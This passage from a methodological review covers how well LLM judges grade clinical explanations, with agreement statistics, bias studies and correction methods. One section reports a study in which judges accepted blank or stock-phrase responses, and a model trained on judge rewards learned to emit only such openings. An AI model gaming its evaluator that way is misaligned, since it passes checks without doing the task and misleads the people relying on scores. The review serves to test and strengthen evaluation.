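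Some of this pattern comes from the measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions of ratings. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. If four clinicians all give a summary a 4 and the judge gives it a 5, the divergence is 1, but if two of the clinicians also give it a 5, the divergence falls to 0.31. The measure also ignores how far apart the ratings are, so when all the clinicians give a 4, a 5 from the judge produces the same divergence as a 1.

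Pakull and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is stricter where clinicians agree. On average, the judges' ratings were slightly closer to the clinicians' median on the clear cases. The two results are compatible if the judges were often one point too high, because at least one clinician may share the higher rating on a divided case, but none does on a unanimous case. The audit therefore shows that judges make mistakes on clear cases that disagreement among clinicians cannot explain, but not that their largest mistakes occur there.

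When the judges compared two discharge summaries, their accuracy instead rose sharply from the cases that divided the clinicians most to those with moderate agreement, then leveled off. Replacing the panel with GPT-OSS-120b still changed the winner in 41.7% of comparisons (95% confidence interval 26.9% to 58.4%). The rate ranged from 22.9% for which summary seemed human-written to 54.3% for clinical usefulness.

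### Missed serious errors

The audit's last task was to find dangerous mistakes in letters that explain cancer recommendations to patients. Two oncologists had marked major and critical errors in 710 sections. The judges caught between 13% (MedGemma-27B) and 90% (Qwen3-235B) of these errors, both with detailed rules in their prompts. Even the best judge missed one serious error in ten (95% confidence interval 5% to 18%). It might do worse on new letters, because the researchers picked this judge and prompt for their performance on the original ones.

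Agreement on this task was nevertheless high, with a median Gwet's coefficient of about 0.84. Most sections contained no serious error, and every correct "no error" verdict counts as agreement. The width of the confidence intervals suggests that roughly 80 of the 710 sections contained a serious error. If so, a judge that never reported one would agree with the oncologists on 89% of sections and have a coefficient of about 0.87, even though its sensitivity to errors would be zero.

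The judge that caught the most errors had the lowest agreement coefficient, 0.52, because it also raised many false alarms. An evaluator who chose the judge with the highest agreement would therefore have rejected the one best at finding dangerous mistakes.

### Detailed rules and worked examples

Pakull and colleagues tried to reduce such errors by defining each criterion more exactly, with mixed results. They gave the judges the instructions that had been used to train the clinicians. In pointwise grading, the instructions made all six judges less accurate. In the search for serious errors, they raised four judges' detection rates by 7.5 to 10.2 percentage points but lowered MedGemma-27B's by 9.8 points.

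Examples of graded texts worked better on the whole. They significantly reduced the pointwise errors of three judges and made all six more accurate at comparing summaries, by up to 14.2 points. But when judges looked for serious errors, the examples produced both the largest gain (16.7 points) and the largest loss (14.8 points). No prompt improved all three tasks for any judge. Taking a majority vote of three judges did not clearly help.

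Pakull and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the rules replaced the meaning a model already attaches to a word such as "thorough", while examples refined it. Rules can work, as they did for Collaco and colleagues, who refined theirs on practice questions, whereas the German rules came from a codebook written for people. An evaluator should probably test rules on the judge before relying on them.

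The audit has other limits. All the texts and clinicians came from one German hospital. The researchers tested only open models, because European hospitals often cannot send patient data to outside companies, and compressed some of the larger ones to fit their computers. The judges graded documents, not clinical reasoning, and did not compare them with an expert's reference explanation. A reference might have reduced some of the errors, particularly on thoroughness, by showing the judge what a complete text contains.

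### The same verdict for different reasons

A judge can also agree with a clinician by accident. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three judges could tell when a chatbot's reply to a patient left out something important. The test used 540 replies that clinicians had checked for omissions and 1,281 conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark with criteria written by clinicians.

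When the judge and the clinician both called a reply incomplete, they named the same main omission in 24.6% of cases, partly overlapping omissions in 45.2%, and entirely different ones in 30.2%. In one case, a pregnant woman had asked about lifting weights. The clinician objected that the reply did not warn her against weights that could fall on her abdomen. The judge flagged missing advice about when to stop exercising and about conditions such as preeclampsia. A developer who revised the reply to satisfy the judge would still have left out the clinician's warning.

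Another language model, GPT-5 Mini, decided whether the reasons matched, so the percentages include its errors. The judge only had to mention the clinician's concern to get a match, whatever else it listed. A stricter definition would have lowered the share of full matches.

The judges were also poor at telling complete replies from incomplete ones. DeLucia and colleagues measured this with the AUC, the chance that a judge scores a randomly chosen complete reply above a randomly chosen incomplete one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the judges ranged from 0.49 to 0.66. This range excludes one method on HealthBench, for which the judges and the reference labels used the same checklist.

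The F1 scores look much better than this, but even the best on HealthBench, 0.83, was lower than the 0.87 a judge would have scored by calling every reply incomplete. That baseline is high because 77% of the replies were incomplete by the study's definition. Adding examples and more explicit instructions to one prompt raised GPT-5 Mini's F1 from 0.54 to 0.67 but lowered its AUC from 0.64 to 0.58. The new prompt made the judge more likely to call replies incomplete, but no better at recognizing which ones were. Li and colleagues describe a medical-education judge that marked leniently until it was told to be stricter. The same caution applies there, because changing a judge's strictness can improve its agreement without improving its judgment.

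Reading a sample of the judge's reasons is the most direct way to find accidental agreement. Reading its disagreements with experts also helps. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026), the judge's kappa with medical experts was 0.649, and a senior physician sorted 74 of the disagreements into six recurring patterns. These patterns give a developer more specific problems to fix than the kappa does. Step-by-step grading makes accidental agreement less likely because the judge has to decide on each point separately.

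### Length and fluency

Judges and clinicians may also agree because both respond to the same superficial feature, such as length. In the Real-POCQi comparisons, physicians tended to favor the longer answer. GPT-5.5's win difference for completeness was +29 points when its answer was longer and −41 when it was shorter. For accuracy, the figures were +2 and −23. Judges agreed with physicians most closely on completeness, where Feng and colleagues note that both tended to prefer longer answers.

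Length can be a fair sign of completeness, since a longer answer can cover more. The comparison does not show whether the judges checked the content of the extra text. Researchers could test this by padding some answers with repetition and shortening others without removing any clinical point. A judge that assesses content should not change its verdicts.

*BanTMedQA* (2026), a set of medical questions in Bangla, suggests that style can inflate scores. On the standard Bangla questions, its judge rated all eight models higher than human assessors did. GPT-5-Mini scored 80.2% with the judge and 57.6% with the assessors, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 82.5% and 65.7%. Claude's lead was therefore about 8 points with the assessors but only 2 with the judge. The researchers suggest that the judge rewarded fluent, wordy and confident answers even when they were incomplete or subtly wrong. This is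 plausible, but the scores alone cannot distinguish a preference for style from a failure to notice medical errors. Philipp and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that judges may favor their own outputs, which could also distort such comparisons.

### Empty answers that pass

Giving a judge a reference answer does not guarantee that it assesses the content of the response. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave judges a question, the correct reference answer and a response that was either a blank space, a punctuation mark or a stock phrase that introduces a solution. The judges had to decide whether the response matched the reference. The researchers also measured each judge's agreement with humans on 500 ordinary answers.

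| Judge | Kappa with humans on ordinary answers | Empty responses accepted, average | Empty responses accepted, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.88 | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.81 | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 12.6% | 31.0% |

Qwen2.5-72B agreed closely with humans but accepted two thirds of the empty responses. The smaller Qwen2.5-7B had a lower kappa but accepted far fewer of them. Kappa did not reveal the larger model's weakness because it was measured on a validation sample of ordinary attempts at the questions.

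The researchers found this weakness while training a model with a judge's verdicts as the reward. The model stopped solving problems and produced short opening phrases instead, because the judge accepted them. Evaluators who only grade finished clinical explanations will rarely see an empty one, but the risk is greater for those who train a model on the judge's scores, since training favors whatever the judge accepts.

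Letting the judge reason first and taking a majority of five verdicts was not a reliable defense. It reduced Qwen2.5-72B's average acceptance rate from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 12.6% to 40.4%. Removing the question from the prompt worked much better on a set of school arithmetic problems, where Qwen2.5-72B's rate fell from 87.6% to zero. The judge may have been solving the problems itself and approving its own solutions. On a set of general reasoning questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. A judge of clinical explanations also usually needs to see the question.

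Training helped most. Zhao and colleagues trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 additional examples of contentless openings marked as wrong. It accepted 0.1% of the empty responses on average and had a kappa of 0.90 with humans. All these judges date from 2025 or earlier, and the questions were mostly mathematics and general reasoning, so the rates are weak evidence about current judges of clinical text. An evaluator can repeat the test with little effort by adding some blank, irrelevant and merely introductory explanations to the validation set and checking that the judge rejects them.

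### Whether a stable bias matters

Pakull and colleagues point out that a judge with a known bias may still rank versions of one model consistently, provided the evaluator reports the bias with the score. Comparing the versions cancels out a constant error in ratings. For yes-or-no verdicts, a constant bias makes the difference between versions look smaller but does not reverse it, as long as the judge does better than guessing.

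This defense depends on the judge making the same kinds of error on both versions. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, separates the two parts of the result:

judged improvement = J × true improvement + effect of changed error rates

Here J is the judge's sensitivity plus its specificity minus 1, measured on the old version. If sensitivity is 90% and specificity is 80%, J is 0.7. If the share of correct explanations then rises from 60% to 64% and the judge's error rates stay the same, the measured improvement will be 0.7 × 4, or 2.8 points. Now suppose the new version is still right 60% of the time but writes more persuasively, so the judge accepts 30% of its wrong explanations instead of 20%. The measured improvement will be 0.10 × 0.40, or 4 points, even though the share of correct explanations hasn't changed.

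Li tested the defense on software agents, whose work can be checked by running it. Three judges assessed 20 pairs of related agents, mostly an older and a newer version, on 250 programming tasks. In 32 of the 60 combinations of judge and pair, the judge's error rates had changed enough to detectably distort the comparison. In eight, the judge's results alone indicated an improvement that the software tests could not establish. The judges also accepted more failed solutions from the more capable agents. A better clinical model might also make mistakes that are harder to spot, though no one has shown this for explanations.

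The defense has some merit, because the judges could usually tell a much better agent from a much worse one. Across all the agents, their rankings had correlations of 0.71 to 0.79 with the rankings from the tests. They were less reliable at comparing successive versions, which often differ by only a few points. Correcting the comparison with a judge's error rates on the old version raised the average error from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points, because the correction magnifies any change in those rates. Clinicians therefore have to grade some explanations from both the old and new versions to establish that a judge's bias is stable.

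## Correcting the automated score and deciding what clinicians must read

When clinicians have graded some of the explanations that a judge graded, an evaluator can use their grades to correct the judge's overall agreement rate and to help decide which of the remaining explanations a clinician should read.

### Correcting for known error rates

A judge accepts an explanation either because it is a true match and the judge recognizes it, or because it is a non-match and the judge misses the difference. The share it accepts is therefore

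observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The hypothetical judge in the first section accepted 90 of 100 explanations, with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 30%. The formula gives (0.90 + 0.30 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.30 − 1) = 0.20 / 0.25 = 0.80, which is the share the clinicians accepted.

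The denominator is J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts matches and non-matches equally often. Dividing by a small J magnifies every error in the other figures. If J is 0.25, an error of one percentage point in the observed rate becomes an error of four points in the corrected rate.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges and adds a confidence interval that covers uncertainty in both the error rates and the observed rate. The paper also shows that the raw score can be too high or too low. A judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity overstates true rates below 75% and understates those above. In simulations of this judge, the usual 95% interval around the raw score almost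 never contained the true rate, while the corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time.

### The correction applied to CGBench

The CGBench judge reported that 70.4% of GPT-4o's explanations agreed with the curators' when the model had 30 examples. In the small manual check by Queen and colleagues, the judge had a sensitivity of 1.00 and a specificity of 0.45. With these figures, the corrected rate is

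(0.704 + 0.45 − 1) / (1.00 + 0.45 − 1) = 0.154 / 0.45 ≈ 0.34

About half of the reported matches would then be false.

Without the examples, the reported rate was 48.6%, which the formula corrects to −14%, an impossible value. A judge with a specificity of 0.45 accepts 55% of non-matches, so it should accept about 55% of the explanations even if none of them match. Its specificity would have to be at least 0.51 for it to accept only 48.6%. Sampling error could almost explain the gap, but only if hardly any of the explanations were true matches. More likely, the error rates from the manual check do not hold for this set, possibly because the check left out the neutral cases.

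The error rates are also very uncertain. Across the specificity range calculated earlier for 20 non-matches (0.26 to 0.66), the corrected value of the 70.4% score ranges from 0 to about 55%. The upper limit could be higher, because a sensitivity of 1.00 measured on about 20 matches is compatible with a true value as low as 0.84. These calculations illustrate the method and are not a new estimate of GPT-4o's performance on the benchmark.

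### How many explanations clinicians need to check

The next table shows how the range narrows as clinicians check more non-matches. The middle column uses the CGBench figures. The last column is for a hypothetical better judge that grades the same explanations with a specificity of 0.90 and an observed rate of 41%. Both columns assume a sensitivity of exactly 1.00 and ignore sampling error in the observed rate.

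| Non-matches checked | Corrected rate if measured specificity is 0.45 | Corrected rate if measured specificity is 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0% to 55% | 15% to 39% |
| 100 | 17% to 46% | 28% to 37% |
| 200 | 23% to 43% | 30% to 37% |
| 400 | 26% to 41% | 32% to 36% |

For the weaker judge, even 400 non-matches leave a range of about 15 points. The better judge achieves a narrower range with 100.

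Clinicians would have to grade about 150 explanations to find 100 non-matches in a set where two thirds are non-matches. But if they graded a random 150, they could ignore the weaker judge. If 34% of those explanations were true matches, the clinicians' grades alone would give a range of about 27% to 42% for the match rate, much narrower than the 17% to 46% from correcting the judge.

Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction gives a more precise answer than the clinicians' grades alone, assuming that the judge can grade an unlimited number of explanations. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85%. If both are 90%, the correction helps only when the true rate is between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on comparisons of chatbot answers was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark.

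They also give an example in which about 200 checked items produce an interval less than 0.1 wide, for a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity and an observed rate of 30%. This case is unusually favorable because the corrected rate is exactly zero, so the part of the interval below zero is cut off. If the observed rate were 50%, the same formula would give an interval about 0.21 wide, and narrowing it to 0.1 would take roughly 900 items.

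An evaluator can save some work by choosing how many matches and non-matches to check. Lee and colleagues suggest a pilot with about ten of each, then more checks of whichever type adds more uncertainty. For the same judge and an observed rate of 50%, their rule would divide 200 checks into about 127 non-matches and 73 matches. But the evaluator must not choose items by the judge's verdict, because if clinicians checked only explanations the judge had rejected, its specificity would appear to be 100%.

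### Why each system needs its own error rates

Reusing one set of error rates for every system would save clinicians' time, but as Li found with software agents, the rates can change from one system to the next. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two judges grade two small models' answers to questions from MMLU-Pro, a test covering many academic subjects. The table gives J for each combination of judge and model.

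| Subject and judge | J on Gemma 3 12B's answers | J on Qwen 2.5 7B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Math, Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Math, Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In biology, both judges were much worse at telling Gemma 3's correct answers from its incorrect ones. Self-preference might explain this for Gemma 4, but not for Mistral Large, which belongs to another model family.

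Correcting two systems' scores with the same judge error rates can make the better system look worse. Suppose system A is right 60% of the time and the judge grades it with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity, so it accepts 62% of A's explanations. System B is right 65% of the time, but the judge accepts only 80% of its correct explanations, perhaps because their style is unfamiliar. With the same specificity, the judge accepts 59% of B's explanations overall. Correcting both scores with A's error rates gives 60% for A and 56% for B, which widens A's lead from 3 points to 4 even though B is the better system.

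Fiedler found a reversal of this kind in the real data, where a comparison using shared error rates gave a high-confidence result in the wrong direction. An evaluator can check for this problem by estimating J separately for each system and calculating a confidence interval for the difference. An interval that includes zero is not enough to justify sharing error rates, because a small sample may fail to detect a real difference.

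### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference avoids estimating sensitivity and specificity. It measures how far the judge's average differs from the clinicians' on a random sample, then subtracts that difference from the judge's average on the other explanations:

estimate = judge's rate on the rest − (judge's rate on the sample − clinicians' rate on the sample)

In a hypothetical example, a system writes 2,000 explanations and clinicians grade a random 200 of them. The judge accepts 70% of the other 1,800.

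| | Clinicians accept | Clinicians reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 102 | 40 | 142 |
| Judge rejects | 8 | 50 | 58 |
| Total | 110 | 90 | 200 |

On the sample, the judge accepts 71% of explanations and the clinicians accept 55%. Subtracting this 16-point difference from the judge's overall acceptance rate of 70% gives a corrected estimate of 54%.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this method is more precise in large samples than the Rogan–Gladen correction. It also describes a refinement, PPI++, that weights the judge's scores by how well they predict the clinicians' grades. A weight of 0 ignores the judge, and a weight of 1 gives the ordinary method. The best weight in this example is about 0.52.

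| Method | Estimate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' 200 grades alone | 55% | ±6.9 points |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 53% | ±12 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 54% | ±6.8 points |
| PPI++ | 54% | ±6.0 points |

This judge is so inaccurate that the ordinary method gains little over using the clinicians' grades alone. With PPI++, the judge's 1,800 extra verdicts help about as much as 67 more grades from clinicians would.

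Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, gives a formula for planning such a study. If *n*\* is the number of explanations that clinicians would have to grade without a judge, *N* is the number the judge grades, and *R*² is the squared correlation between judge and clinicians, then

*N* / *n*\* = 1 + (1 − *R*²)(1 − π) / π

where π is the share of the *N* explanations that clinicians also grade. With an *R*² of 0.7, 65 clinician grades and 2,000 judge scores are as informative as 200 clinician grades. However many explanations the judge grades, clinicians still have to grade at least *n*\*(1 − *R*²), or 60 in this case. In the healthcare studies that Li and colleagues reviewed, the median correlation was 0.69, which gives an *R*² of about 0.48. Clinicians would then have to grade about 110 explanations instead of 65. The formula needs an estimate of *R*² from a pilot study,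 and an optimistic estimate would leave the main study too small.

Ordinary prediction-powered inference assumes that clinicians grade a random sample. Suppose a judge has 95% sensitivity and 80% specificity, and researchers deliberately make half of the sample non-matches. The judge accepts 57.5% of the sample, which is 7.5 points above the true rate of 50%. If 80% of the full set are true matches, the judge accepts 80% of them and its score needs no correction, but subtracting 7.5 points gives 72.5%. The Rogan–Gladen formula gives the correct 80% because it assumes only that sensitivity and specificity are the same in the sample and the full set. It therefore suits samples with extra non-matches, while prediction-powered inference suits random ones.

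### Testing whether a judge can stand in for a clinician

The judge's individual verdicts may not be good enough to replace a clinician's, even when the corrected average is accurate. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a test of whether they are in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. At least three people grade a random 50 to 100 items. As in the MedQADE study, researchers hold out each person in turn, then check whether the judge or that person agrees better with the others. The judge gets an allowance for being cheaper than a person, which Calderon et al. set at 0.2 when the people are experts.

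Suppose that clinician A and the judge match the other clinicians equally well on 72 of 100 explanations, A does better on 18 and the judge on 10. A is at least as good as the judge on 90 explanations, and the judge at least as good as A on 82, a gap of 0.08. The test asks whether the gap is reliably below the allowance:

*t* = (0.08 − 0.20) / 0.053 ≈ −2.3

This corresponds to a *p*-value of about 0.01, so the judge passes against A, although A did better almost twice as often. The judge passes the whole test if it passes against at least half of the clinicians after an adjustment for multiple comparisons. Calderon and colleagues suggest a stricter threshold for high-stakes uses.

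The allowance is a serious weakness when bad explanations are rare. Suppose all the clinicians reject the same 5 explanations out of 100. A judge that accepts everything disagrees with each clinician on only those 5, so the gap is 0.05 and the judge passes easily even though its specificity is zero. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified test for rare labels, which evaluators of clinical explanations will often need.

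*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor that needs at least three human grades per item, but not from the same people each time. The test repeatedly draws three human grades per item, replaces one with the judge's, and compares agreement within the original and altered panels. The judge passes if replacing a grade reliably increases disagreement by no more than 10%. This test would fail the judge that accepts everything, because it corrects for chance agreement and allows no increase in disagreement when the human graders never disagree.

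Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets, none of which consisted of clinical explanations. With the default prompt, models passed in 71 of 201 cases (35%). Choosing the best prompt for each case raised this to 95 (47%), although some of the increase may only be due to more attempts. About 100 items were often sufficient for the test. The researchers recommend the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2, since in simulations a judge that answered at random began to pass when agreement fell below 0.1.

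Both tests treat the clinicians' shared opinion as the truth, so a judge can pass by making the same mistakes they do. Passing the newer test supports replacing only one of several grades. In the German hospital audit, replacing the whole panel with one judge changed more than half of the ratings of individual texts.

### Screening judges before clinicians are available

Evaluators can rule out some judges before any clinician grades an explanation. DeShong and colleagues did this in October 2026 for their AI dental hygiene coach. Five judges, three run locally and two hosted by commercial providers, scored responses to 200 scenarios on seven measures. The researchers looked for missing, duplicated or constant scores, then checked whether each local judge agreed with the hosted judges about as well as the hosted judges agreed with each other. They also tested whether judges favored their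 own model family and whether the choice between two coaching models depended on the judge.

The researchers kept two local judges on six of the seven measures because they could not detect a difference between them and the hosted judges. Differences are harder to detect in a small sample, and the researchers acknowledge that this result does not establish equivalence. The checks also showed that some of one coaching model's responses were cut off and that one hosted judge reported hallucinations no other judge found.

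The final stage, comparing the judges with dental hygiene experts, has not taken place. Until it does, the results cannot show that any judge is accurate, because the judges may share the same errors. A language model also wrote the scenarios and reference responses, and no expert has checked them.

Repeatability, like consistency between orders, does not show that a judge is right. DeShong and colleagues did not test repeatability separately, but they cite a study in which two small judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with those of human raters. Frequent disagreement between identical runs still limits a judge's accuracy, just as flips between orders do, and may be enough to reject the judge.

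An evaluator can also test the judge without a clinician by pairing each reference with an explanation of an unrelated case. A judge that accepts these pairs is unsuitable, though rejecting them does not show that it can detect subtle errors.

### Deciding what clinicians read

Once a judge is in use, clinicians can concentrate on the explanations it is most likely to misjudge or those where a mistake would do the most harm. The following rules are reasonable starting points, but the studies described here have not tested them together on clinical explanations.

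| Send to a clinician when | Errors this will miss |
|---|---|
| The verdict changes with the order of the texts | Those the judge makes in both orders |
| Fewer than 15 of 20 repeated runs agree | Those the judge makes consistently |
| Judges from different model families disagree | Those the judges share |
| A mistake could cause serious harm, whatever the verdict | Harms the evaluator did not foresee |
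| A random draw selects the explanation | Rare errors, unless the sample is large |

The first three rules identify unstable verdicts, but most of GPT-4's errors in the study by Wang and colleagues were among its more stable verdicts. A large apparent difference between two texts is also not a safe reason to skip review, because Feng and colleagues found that judges exaggerated the differences between medical AI systems.

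Because some errors could harm patients, clinicians should decide in advance which topics and steps always need review. For the girl with adrenal insufficiency, an explanation that omits fludrocortisone should go to a clinician even if every judge accepts it. Doses, emergency treatment and advice to stop a drug probably also need review every time.

The judge's error rates should also influence whether clinicians focus on the explanations it accepts or those it rejects. In the manual check of the CGBench judge, its rejections were reliable but its acceptances were not, so clinicians who reviewed only the rejected explanations would miss nearly all of its errors.

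Suppose a judge with 95% sensitivity and 70% specificity grades 1,000 explanations, of which 200 are non-matches. It rejects 180 explanations and accepts 820, including 60 non-matches. If clinicians also read 100 accepted explanations with unstable verdicts and find 25 non-matches among them, 35 remain among the other 720, or about 5%. Clinicians can estimate this rate only by auditing a random sample of those 720. If they audit 100 and find no non-matches, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

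These rules send clinicians a disproportionate number of difficult cases, so the correction should not treat the resulting grades as a random sample. Kim shows how to include these grades by weighting each one by 1 divided by the explanation's known chance of selection. This requires every explanation to have some chance of selection, which is another reason for a random audit.

The same approach lets clinicians grade more of the material that the judge predicts poorly. In one of Kim's examples, the judge predicts clinicians' grades well on half of 1,000 items (*R*² of 0.8) and poorly on the other half (0.3). To match the precision of 200 clinician grades, clinicians need to grade 33 items from the first half and 61 from the second, for a total of 94, compared with about 101 if the sampling rate is the same for both halves. The saving is modest, so harm is usually a better reason than precision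 for reading some types of explanation more often.

### What to report

*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) includes a checklist that first asks whether the judge evaluates other models' output or labels other text. For clinical explanations graded against a reference, readers also need:

- the judge's exact version, prompt and settings, and the rule for combining repeated runs
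- who wrote the references, and what counted as a match
- the flip rate after an order swap, and which position the flips favored
- how many explanations clinicians checked, how they were selected, and how many were non-matches
- agreement among the clinicians, including the result for a held-out clinician
- sensitivity and specificity for each system graded, with confidence intervals
- the raw agreement rate beside the corrected one, with the correction method and an interval that includes uncertainty in the error rates
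- which explanations went to clinicians, and what a random audit of the rest found
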